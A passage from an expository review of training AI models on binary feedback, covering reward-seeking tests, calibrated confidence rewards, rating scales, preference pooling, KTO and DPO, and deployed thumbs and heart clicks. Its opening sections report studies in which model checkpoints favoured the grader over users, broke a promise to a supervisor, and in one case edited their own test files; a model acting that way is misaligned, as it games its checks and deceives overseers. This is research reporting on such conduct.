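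*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, introduces a test that separates the two aims. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To change that belief, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python code, and users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If each tended towards the style that its documents attributed to the grader, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

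The documents needed two opposing preferences because, in early trials with only one, models inferred that everyone else shared it. The documents described only the preferences of people and graders, not model responses, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise this as a test.

The researchers first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please. But the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tests, possibly because the original model already did.

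They then tested four checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

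A further experiment looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
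| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time. The large gap is therefore mostly due to the documents that said the grader rewarded honesty, which nearly stopped the behaviour. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model valued honesty, when its honesty depended on the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

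Models that had learned to cheat on their checks were also more reward-seeking. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b with pass/fail rewards until it learned to edit the files containing its tests. On short Python tasks, the copy shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

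These results are good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but the evidence of growth comes from one training run. No comparison run used a different kind of reward, so the results don't show whether pass/fail labels encourage reward-seeking more than other rewards would. For example, a model trained on users' approval might similarly learn to flatter them.

### Guessing and honest confidence

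Under a 0/1 reward, guessing never scores lower than abstaining. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, giving it scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the model states its guess tentatively or as fact.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and its reward is

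c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81.

If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only if q = p, so honest confidence gives the highest expected reward. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.40 at a confidence of 1. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², which increases with p, so the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

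Some rewards for honest confidence lack this second property. If the penalty is the logarithmic loss, −log q for a correct answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, an honest answer with a 10% chance of being right earns −0.23 on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0.

Damani and colleagues' reward still gives a model no incentive to abstain. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, honestly reported with 10% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.01, slightly more than the 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. But a user or another program can now use the reported confidence to decide whether to ignore the guess.

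They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They then tested the models on the original questions and on six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
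|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward and a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibrated reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibrated reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The model trained with the binary reward answered 37% of questions wrongly, and its calibration error was also 0.37, the same as if it had always reported complete certainty. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unequal because this model had not been trained to state its confidence. The classifier is a stronger baseline, but it requires training and running a second large model.

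When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics problems instead, the calibrated reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was almost the same (72.7% compared with 72.9%). On unfamiliar datasets, the error fell from 0.49 to 0.25, which is still large enough to mislead someone who relied on the stated confidence.

### Calibrated judges

The calibrated reward still requires a checker that knows the right answer. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) replace the checker with a language model judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. That probability becomes the reward, so the reward can be 0.8 instead of only 1 or 0. They ask the judge each question twice, once with the options in each order, average the results and adjust the probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

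The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Training kept GRPO's groups of eight attempts per problem but did not divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. One set of runs used a broad selection of mathematics problems, and another used only the 1,758 problems that the model solved at most three times in eight attempts. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 test problems.

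| Reward | Broad selection | Hard problems only |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Random labels | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | – |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 75.3% |
| Answer key and partial credit from the judge | – | 75.7% |

On the broad selection, the calibrated judge did as well as the answer key without seeing any reference answers. The random labels are an important control because earlier research found that Qwen models can improve even when their rewards are random. That finding also makes it less certain that Zhu and colleagues' results, which come from Qwen models, hold for other models.

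In the first set of runs, 57% of the groups of attempts were all correct or all wrong. A judge can still give the model something to learn from when every attempt fails. In the runs on hard problems, the judge estimated where each solution first went wrong and gave more credit to attempts that got further. Combining this partial credit with grading by the answer key produced the highest accuracy, but the lead over the answer key alone was well within the margin of error.

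The judge was least reliable on the hard problems, where a substitute for the answer key would be most useful. On average, it gave the model's answers a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, so the rewards favoured correct answers much less strongly than the answer key's 1 and 0. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

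The researchers found no sign that the model had learned to exploit the judge, but the runs lasted only 50 or 100 steps. The judge is a product of their own company, FuturixAI, and they ran each setup only once. The calibrated judge's lead over the ordinary one was also too small to rule out chance.

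## What one label leaves out: strength, reasons, criteria and differences between people

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer doesn't show whether the answer was adequate or excellent, and a thumbs-down doesn't show whether it was wrong, rude or dangerous. Once developers pool many users' clicks, they also can't tell whether the people who disapproved were slightly annoyed or seriously harmed. Developers can recover some of this information, but only by asking more of the labellers or assuming more about them.

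### How good is "good"?

The strength of people's preferences matters when a developer has to choose between two improvements. Suppose one version of a chatbot gives better answers about kettles and another gives better answers about medicines. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can always pick the better version from data that show only which answer to each prompt is better. Two groups of users can agree on the better answer to every prompt, while one group cares mostly about kettles and the other about medicines. Their data are identical, so any method picks the same version for both groups and is wrong for one of them. Binary labels from perfectly consistent people also omit this information, because both groups could approve exactly the same answers.

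One remedy is a rating scale with more than two grades. In an experiment from *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a member of the research team rated the behaviour of a simulated running robot on scales with two to eight grades. Robots trained on three to seven grades performed better than those trained on two or eight. Presumably, two grades left out useful information and eight were hard to use consistently. The experiment had only one rater and three training runs per scale, so it is weak evidence about the best number of grades.

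Few other comparisons of feedback formats include binary labels. Metz and colleagues compared ratings with five other kinds of feedback, but the ratings ran from 1 to 10, and a program computed them from the true reward. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's assistant on heart reactions, did test binary labels. They trained one reward model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from separate conversations and another on pairwise comparisons, then had both rank answers to the same prompt. The model trained on comparisons did better, but its lead shrank with more data and became marginal above 100,000 examples. The test probably favoured that model, because training on comparisons already involves ranking answers to the same prompt.

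In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) simulated finding the best few of up to 160 candidates on a small budget. The simulated evaluators could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down with 75% accuracy, or compare candidates with 85% accuracy at a higher cost. With thumbs alone, the chosen candidates fell short of the true best by 1.3 to 16 times as much as with a mixture of both. The mixture started mostly with thumbs, to separate promising candidates from hopeless ones, and later moved to comparisons between candidates near the cutoff.

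How much the thumbs contributed depended on the resources each comparison required. When a comparison required 2 units, comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture. Raising this to 3 units increased the shortfall by between 57% and 167% for comparisons alone, but by only 43% to 88% for the mixture. Giving half of the evaluators a stricter threshold and half a more lenient one hardly changed the results. In this simulation, binary labels worked well as a first filter that required few resources, but badly as the only source of information about the best candidates.

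### Ratings and comparisons from people

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and pairwise comparisons of the same chatbot answers, then checked whether the higher-rated answer also won the comparison. The table sorts 500 pairs that people judged in both formats.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
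| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the formats disagree for about 60% of pairs. In three quarters of those cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which is a mild disagreement. But when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Part of this is ordinary disagreement between people, since a single annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time.

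Their study used a seven-point scale rather than binary labels. About 80% of the answers received more than 4 points. If everything above 4 counted as good and the rest as bad, two independently chosen answers would get the same label 68% of the time. On the seven-point scale, only 41% of pairs were tied.

The format also affects how a trained model scores. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. Human judges then compared the picks with answers from a reference model. Picks based on comparisons won 45.1% of the time, picks based on ratings 39.2%, and randomly chosen answers 33.9%. When the judges instead rated each answer separately, ratings gave a slightly larger improvement over random choice (5.0 points) than comparisons did (4.3 points). Many tests of KTO and BCO used pairwise win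 rates, so they may have understated what models learn from judgments of single answers.

People can also show how strongly they prefer one option to another. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaced the choice between two robot trajectories with a slider. Suppose the coffee robot's owner would move the slider all the way only for the largest difference between any two routes, which is the gap of 5 between the wall route and the laptop route. The wall route is worth 3 to her and the rug route 2, so she moves the slider a fifth of the way towards the wall route, and the robot learns that this gap is a fifth of the largest one. The slider position gives the robot an equation that her preferences must satisfy, whereas a choice would give it only an inequality.

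In user studies with a robot that served drinks, Wilde and colleagues found that slider answers led to significantly better learning than plain choices. However, according to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), users found comparisons with an "about equal" option slightly but consistently easier than sliders.

### Reading strength from response times

People tend to decide faster when the options differ more. The response-time test described earlier relies on this tendency, which can also reveal the strength of a preference without any extra question. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) describes this tendency with the drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology. While a person thinks, her leaning wanders at random and also drifts towards the better option at a speed v equal to the difference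 in value between the options. She chooses one option when her leaning reaches b and the other when it reaches −b. The boundary b measures how cautious she is.

If an observer ignores the times, this is the Bradley-Terry model again, and the better option wins with probability σ(2bv). The average time also has a simple formula. Her leaning ends at b or −b, and its average end point is b(2σ(2bv) − 1). Drifting at speed v for an average time T covers an average distance of vT, so

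T = b(2σ(2bv) − 1)/v.

The table uses b = 1.

| Difference in value v | Probability of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 99.3% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

When the difference grows from 2.5 to 5, the probability barely changes, but the average response time halves. Response times can therefore measure the strength of a preference even when the choices are almost always the same. In principle, the same reasoning applies to an approval click if the person's threshold for approving is treated as the second option, but Echenique and colleagues tested only choices between two options.

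A decision can also be slow because the difference between the options is hard to see. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes this case from options that are close in value. It models the log-odds of a choice as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value that the person would find after careful thought, β is how much attention she gives to that difference, and η is a habit, such as favouring the first answer. Suppose η is 0. If β = 1 and Δ = 0.2, she chooses the better answer 55% of the time. She does the same if β = 0.1 and Δ = 2, perhaps because the worse answer contains an error that takes an hour to check. Because the probabilities are equal, no number of choices can distinguish the two cases.

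Response times might not distinguish a small difference from an overlooked one either, because both would produce a slow drift. In data on visual judgments, Xing found that response times contained information missing from single choices about the size of a difference. However, people in the same data varied sixfold in how sharply they distinguished the options. Overlooked differences are also a problem for binary labels, since a person may give a thumbs-up because an answer is good or because its fault is well hidden.

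### When detail adds noise

Asking people how strong their preferences are can make the data worse. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) study binary comparisons in which people also say how strongly they prefer the winner, and prove that discarding this extra information can produce a more accurate ranking. The result doesn't directly concern approval labels.

Suppose people prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons and, whichever they prefer, call the preference "strong" half of the time. If a slight win counts as 1 point and a strong win as 2, with losses subtracted, A gains an average of 0.3 points per comparison, with a variance of 2.41. If every win counts as 1, A gains an average of 0.2 points, with a variance of 0.96. The number of comparisons needed for a reliable ranking is roughly proportional to the variance divided by the square of the average. By that measure, counting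 strength takes about 12% more comparisons.

The proof assumes that people are just as likely to call a preference strong when the options are nearly equal as when they are far apart. The reported strengths are then pure noise, so dropping them is bound to help. Real answers probably contain some information about the size of the gap. Even so, Xu and colleagues report that film ratings from the MovieLens website support their conclusion, which suggests that the noise can outweigh the information in practice too.

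Developers often discard preference strength. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes projects that collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary signal to train the reward model.

Scales also differ in how much work they require. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, 20 participants averaged 14.0 ratings per minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Each comparison covers two behaviours, so they judged more behaviours per minute by comparing (17.4). *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) found that people took longest per question when they had to invent their own numerical scale. Many said they struggled to adjust it because they had to remember all their earlier ratings. Ordinary ratings seem manageable. The eight people who rated robot movements for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) generally didn't find it difficult,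 although they often gave different ratings to movements with similar true rewards. With a binary label, the labeller doesn't have to choose a number, but still has to decide how good a behaviour must be to count as "good".

### Separate labels for separate criteria

A rating on a finer scale still doesn't show what was wrong with an answer. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are false, 5% are rude and 1% are dangerous, independently of one another. A user who rejects every faulty answer gives a thumbs-down to about 15% of them. About two thirds of those thumbs-downs go to false answers and about one in fifteen to dangerous ones. A model that learns from the overall label will mostly learn to avoid falsehoods, even if the developer considers one dangerous answer worse than a hundred false ones.

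If each criterion has its own binary label, the developer can give danger a hundred times the weight of falsehood and change the weights later without collecting new labels. With three criteria, labelers must make three judgments per answer instead of one.

Separate labels also show where judges disagree. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) had people and language models grade explanations of software failures, with a pass or fail for each criterion. The language models were a good substitute for people in judging whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a fix. But people passed 58% of the explanations on brevity, while the language models passed about 90%. An overall label would have combined these results, so a developer might have distrusted the models on every criterion or on none.

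Researchers disagree about whether each criterion needs more than two grades. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) uses 2,593 criteria to evaluate AI agents that write research reports. Agreement between human and AI graders was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades, and 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also give partial credit. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the grades more discriminating. But some of the drop comes from how agreement is measured, because random guessing scores 0.50 with two equally common grades and 0.33 with three.

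In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) argues for adding a third grade to pass and fail. A pass shows that an answer exceeded the cutoff for a criterion, but not by how much. Suppose politeness scores follow a normal distribution centred on the cutoff, with a standard deviation of 1. If training makes every score 1.5 times as far from the cutoff, rude answers become ruder and polite ones more polite, but half of the answers still pass. With a second cutoff at 1, the share of answers with the top grade would rise from 16% to 25%, and the developer would notice the change.

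Cole constructed 14 such changes from an AI judge's grades of mathematics and science answers on seven criteria. None of the changes were visible in pass/fail grades, but all were visible with three grades. A statistical test on 1,024 answers had at least a 96.5% chance of detecting changes by a factor of 1.5. The underlying model fitted these answers approximately but failed on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, so the numbers may not carry over to other subjects. Cole recommends asking whether an answer meets each criterion fully, partially or not at all.

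These two findings can both be true, because a third grade can contain information that two grades lack even if judges agree on it less often. How much disagreement a scale causes also depends on the task. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three numerical scales and found that people and AI judges agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5. On that scale, AI judges were almost perfectly consistent with each other about whether two sentences meant the same thing (0.97 out of 1) but much less consistent about the quality of summaries (0.57). People were consistent about both.

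More detail per judgment usually means fewer judgments for the same money. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024) studies this trade-off in text-to-image models. For a fixed budget, detailed feedback sometimes led to worse models than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it helped in controlled settings where the researchers knew which attributes mattered. A developer who already knows that safety and truth matter can therefore expect more from separate labels than one who has to guess the criteria.

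People can also state their standards directly. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), users set two limits for each objective, one for what they would accept and one for what they would like. The coffee robot's owner could ask it never to spill more than 10 millilitres and preferably to spill less than 2. These limits make explicit the reference point that a binary label leaves hidden. In a user study, the method led to significantly better results than pairwise comparisons, but participants found it more complex.

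### Comments in words

A short comment such as "too close to my laptop" can convey the criterion, the reason and what to change. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) uses comments like this to adapt robots to people with paralysis, for whom every extra input can be tiring. Participants watched videos of a robot and gave feedback in three ways. Covering all the options took 153 pairwise comparisons. In the free comments, participants used an average of 73 words, ranging from 4 to 226.

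The robot has to interpret comments, though, and may misunderstand them. Comments are also difficult to test in simulation. Metz and colleagues simulated descriptive feedback, which assigns a value to a whole group of similar situations. It generally gave the best results of the six feedback types they compared across ten environments. But each simulated description included the group's exact average reward, which a person who says "too close to my laptop" doesn't provide.

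Asking annotators for reasons also helps explain why comparisons and ratings disagree. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Those who rated the answers separately marked the dense answer down for its density and for not following the instructions. The comparisons and ratings alone would not have shown that the two groups were applying different criteria.

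### Pooling labels from different people

Pooling labels from different people creates a further problem, because the share who approve doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses. Suppose 100 people judge whether a chatbot should use a joking tone (option A) or a plain one (option B), and each person approves of any option that has positive value to them.

| Option | Approve | Disapprove | Approval rate | Mean value |
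|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: joking | 60 people, +1 each | 40 people, −5 each | 60% | −1.4 |
| B: plain | 50 people, +2 each | 50 people, −0.5 each | 50% | 0.75 |

A developer who maximises approval chooses the joking tone, although 40 people strongly dislike it and the other 60 only slightly enjoy it. The plain tone has a clearly higher mean value.

Choosing the option with the most approvals is approval voting, an election method in which voters can approve as many candidates as they like. The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Peter Fishburn analysed it in the 1970s. It works particularly well if preferences are truly two-valued, so that each voter finds some options acceptable and the rest unacceptable, and has no preference within either group. In a head-to-head vote between A and B, voters who approve of both or neither are then indifferent, so A's lead is the number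 of people who approve only A minus the number who approve only B. This equals A's total approvals minus B's, so the option with the most approvals can't lose a head-to-head vote to any other option.

Approval rate and mean value are sure to rank answers the same way only if everyone also has the same amount at stake. If an acceptable answer is worth 1 to each person and an unacceptable one is worth 0, the mean value equals the approval rate. Those values are a reasonable approximation when people judge whether a program runs, but a poor one when they judge jokes.

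Ignoring strength also has the advantage that people can't gain influence by exaggerating. If the developer asked for scores from −5 to +5 and added them up, someone who mildly disliked jokes could report −5 to gain more influence, whereas binary labels give everyone the same weight. Adding up scores also assumes that one person's −5 means the same as another's.

Inconsistent labels restore some of the lost information, as they do for a single person. If people approve an option with probability σ(value) instead of applying a strict cutoff, the joking tone gets 44% approval and the plain tone 63%. The two tones are now in the same order as their mean values, because people who gain only 1 often withhold their approval. But the orders won't always match. Someone who loses 5 already disapproves 99.3% of the time, so a loss of 50 would hardly change the approval rate.

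In a pairwise comparison with the joking tone, the plain tone would get at least half of the votes in this example, because the 40 people who dislike the joking tone prefer the plain one, and so do at least ten of the people who like both. Comparisons can still lead to the same kind of mistake. Against a tone that everybody values at 0, the joking tone would win by 60 votes to 40, even though its mean value is −1.4.

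Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to pooled comparisons generally leads to a Borda ranking, as Echenique and colleagues explain, citing earlier work. In such a ranking, each option's position depends on how often it beats the others, not on its mean value. The cost can be large. They quote a lower bound on the worst-case ratio between the mean value of the best option and that of the option a method chooses:

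(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

where β is how consistently people choose. For β = 10, the best option can be worth five times as much as the chosen one, even with unlimited comparisons.

Response times offer a way around this limit. Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by how quickly the person made it. With b = 1, a choice made after 0.2 time units has a weight of 4.0, one made after 0.4 has 1.5, and one made after 1 has 0.16. If votes for one option count as positive and votes for the other as negative, the average weighted vote is an unbiased estimate of the mean difference in value. This works even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once. The developer can estimate b from the distribution of response times.

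They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later, aiming to recover the average of the participants' individual preferences from anonymous data. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, ordinary pooling levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994, and the method with response times reached 0.998. The improvement is consistent with the theory, but ordinary pooling was already close. The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary b, so if some people decide faster than others, it will overestimate the strength of their preferences. Standard datasets for training language models don't include response times, although they would be easy to record.

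### Majorities and minorities in KTO and DPO

The training method also affects whose preferences prevail. Ethayarajh and colleagues analyse a prompt with two possible answers, where a share p of people, more than half, prefer answer a and the rest prefer answer b. They prove in their Theorem 4.3 that KTO's best policy always gives the majority's answer, provided good and bad labels have equal weight. DPO's best policy is more likely to give the minority's answer if

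p^(1/β) π_ref(a) < (1 − p)^(1/β) π_ref(b).

For example, suppose 60% of people prefer a, but the reference model gives a only 30% of the time. With β = 1, the left side is 0.18 and the right side is 0.28. The best DPO policy therefore gives a 39% of the time and b 61%, while KTO always gives a. With β = 0.1, a more common setting, DPO gives a 96% of the time. The minority's answer, b, would then be more likely than a only if the reference model gave b at least 58 times as often as a.

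The difference comes from the shape of the two loss functions. DPO looks for the reward difference that best explains a 60/40 split and adds it to whatever the reference model already favoured. In KTO, splitting the comparisons gives answer a a "good" label with a share of p and a "bad" label with a share of 1 − p. If u is its scaled distance from the reference point, the average loss is

p(1 − σ(u)) + (1 − p)σ(u) = p − (2p − 1)σ(u).

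As long as p is above one half, raising u lowers this loss, so a keeps gaining probability until b has none left. The binary labels alone don't cause this, because BCO's logarithmic loss is lowest where σ(u) = p, so a 60% majority raises u only moderately.

Following the majority makes sense when labellers disagree because some of them made mistakes. If 60% of labellers say that a medicine is safe for children and 40% have misread the question, the chatbot should always give the majority's answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues see the theorem mainly as protection against contradictory data of this kind. Following the majority is less appealing when people want different things. If 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% need detailed ones, a model that always gives short answers never gives the second group what it needs.

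DPO doesn't reliably protect that group, though. When it favours the minority's answer, it does so because the reference model already gave that answer often, not because the minority has more at stake. Both methods would treat 40 people who are mildly bored by an answer the same as 40 people who find it deeply offensive.

### Learning from binary feedback for one person

If users want different things, a developer can train a separate version of the model for each of them. Ma and colleagues do this with C-BPO. Its binary feedback comes from who wrote a text, not from clicks. The user's own past texts count as good examples, and texts by other users count as bad ones. Each user gets a small set of additional model parameters, trained on these examples.

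Counting everyone else's writing as bad causes an obvious problem. If all users write short, factual headlines, the model learns to avoid short, factual headlines. Ma and colleagues therefore treat the other users' texts as a mixture of good and bad examples and subtract an estimate of the good part, much as Xu and Denil did for a robot whose attempts included unlabelled successes. The loss is

L₊ + max(0, L_others − αL₋)/(1 − α).

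L₊ is the loss on the user's own texts when they are treated as good, L₋ is the loss on the same texts when they are treated as bad, and L_others is the loss on other people's texts when they are treated as bad. The coefficient α measures how much the user has in common with the others. It is estimated from numerical representations of their texts and should be higher for users with more ordinary tastes.

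The table shows how closely the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model matched what users had written. The measure, ROUGE-1, is based on the words two texts share, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.341 | 0.287 | 0.246 | 0.119 | 0.409 |
| General training on the task, without the user's texts | 0.357 | 0.289 | 0.253 | 0.200 | 0.514 |
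| Imitating the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| CoPE, a method based on DPO | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

C-BPO has the highest score in every column. KTO and BCO did worse than imitating the user, which supports the view that other people's texts are misleading as bad examples unless the method corrects for what users have in common. Personalisation helped much more on some tasks than others. C-BPO added 0.064 for reviews, where general training hardly helped, but only 0.015 for headlines, where general training produced most of the improvement over the untrained model.

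The scores measure resemblance to a person's past writing, which may differ from what that person would approve of. Someone who writes clumsy reviews might prefer a chatbot that writes better ones. C-BPO also needs other users' texts, which raises privacy concerns, and enough text from the user. When less than about half of a user's history was available, training on 1.5 times as many texts from other people as from the user gave worse results than training on equal numbers.

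## Approval clicks from the users of deployed systems

C-BPO treats a person's past writing as a sign of what that person would approve of. A company that runs a chatbot can ask more directly, by putting approve and disapprove buttons under every answer. The labels concern questions that people really asked, but the company doesn't choose which users give labels, and nobody tells them what standard to apply.

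### Who presses the button

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the feedback buttons that ChatGPT had in May 2023. Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down opened a window for comments, with checkboxes for problems such as a harmful answer. Users who requested a second answer could also mark it as better than the first, worse or the same. The interface could thus collect a binary label, a reason and a comparison. Of the 526 people who completed a survey about this feedback, more than three quarters were between 18 and 34, and 63% were men. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited them through social media, AI forums and a paid survey site, so these figures give only a rough idea of which users click the buttons.

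Most users don't click to rate the responses they get. Meta's users have to press and hold a message to give it a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. If the few who click differ from the rest, their labels will be biased. For example, if dissatisfied users are five times as likely to click as satisfied ones, the labels will overstate dissatisfaction.

| | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users |
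|---|---|---|
| Answers | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Share who click | 1% | 5% |
| Clicks | 80 thumbs-up | 100 thumbs-down |

The developer sees an approval rate of 44%, although 80% of the answers were satisfactory. The true odds of satisfaction are 4 to 1, and the odds among the clicks are a fifth of that, 0.8 to 1. The bias subtracts log 5, or about 1.6, from the log-odds of every answer, as a stricter threshold would. As long as the bias stays the same, the developer can still tell which version of the chatbot is better. For example, if satisfaction rises to 90%, the clicks change to 90 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, and approval rises to 64%.

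Ranking topics by approval rate can give the wrong order when users click more often on some topics than on others. Suppose 90% of programming answers satisfy the user, but only 0.5% of satisfied users click. Personal advice satisfies 70% of users, and 4% of the satisfied ones click. Dissatisfied users click 5% of the time on both topics. Out of 10,000 answers each, programming gets 45 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down (47% approval), while personal advice gets 280 thumbs-up and 150 thumbs-down (65%). Collecting more clicks at these rates would make the developer more certain of the wrong order.

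Such differences probably exist. Han and colleagues found that hearts on Meta's assistant cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and often come at the end of a conversation. The bias can also change as the model improves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic and two academic groups, points out that a more capable model makes fewer basic mistakes for people to complain about. Other kinds of conversation then make up a larger share of the rated ones, even if they are no more common than before.

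### Netflix's thumbs

The design of the button affects how many people use it. In April 2017, Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. According to Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, the stars had confused many members. On shopping sites, a star rating counts towards a public average, whereas Netflix used it to choose suggestions for the person who gave it. In tests, the thumbs increased ratings activity by 200%. Samuelson (2017), in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*, reports that the 2016 test included hundreds of thousands of users.

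A choice among five stars conveys at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits and a thumbs up or down at most 1, so three thumbs can carry slightly more information than the single five-star rating they replace. A count of ratings doesn't show whether Netflix's recommendations improved.

In April 2022 Netflix added a "Two Thumbs Up" button because, according to its *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations*, members' feelings "can go beyond a simple like or dislike". The company had gained more labels by dropping grades, and the new button restored one grade, at the top of the scale. Hypebeast's *Netflix Adds a 'Two Thumbs Up' Rating Button* quotes a Netflix employee as saying that the double thumb had no fixed weight and was one input among others, so it did not simply count as two single thumbs.

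Netflix members also have a reason to rate honestly, because a thumbs-down removes the title from their own homepage. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer may never notice any effect from the rating.

### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues turned hearts into a reward in two stages. They first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. Only 0.1% of messages had hearts, so they raised the share to 10% in the training data to include enough of them. This multiplies every message's odds of a heart by 111, which leaves the order of the messages unchanged.

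The reward model's average score for each version of the chatbot predicted the change in hearts that the version received from users, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions. However, none of these versions had learned to earn hearts, and a score can stop being a good predictor once a model starts to optimise for it.

In the second stage, Han and colleagues trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on three rewards at once. Two came from models trained on expert annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The third was the predicted chance of a heart, weighted 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. Each version then answered about a million prompts from real users.

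| Weight of the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

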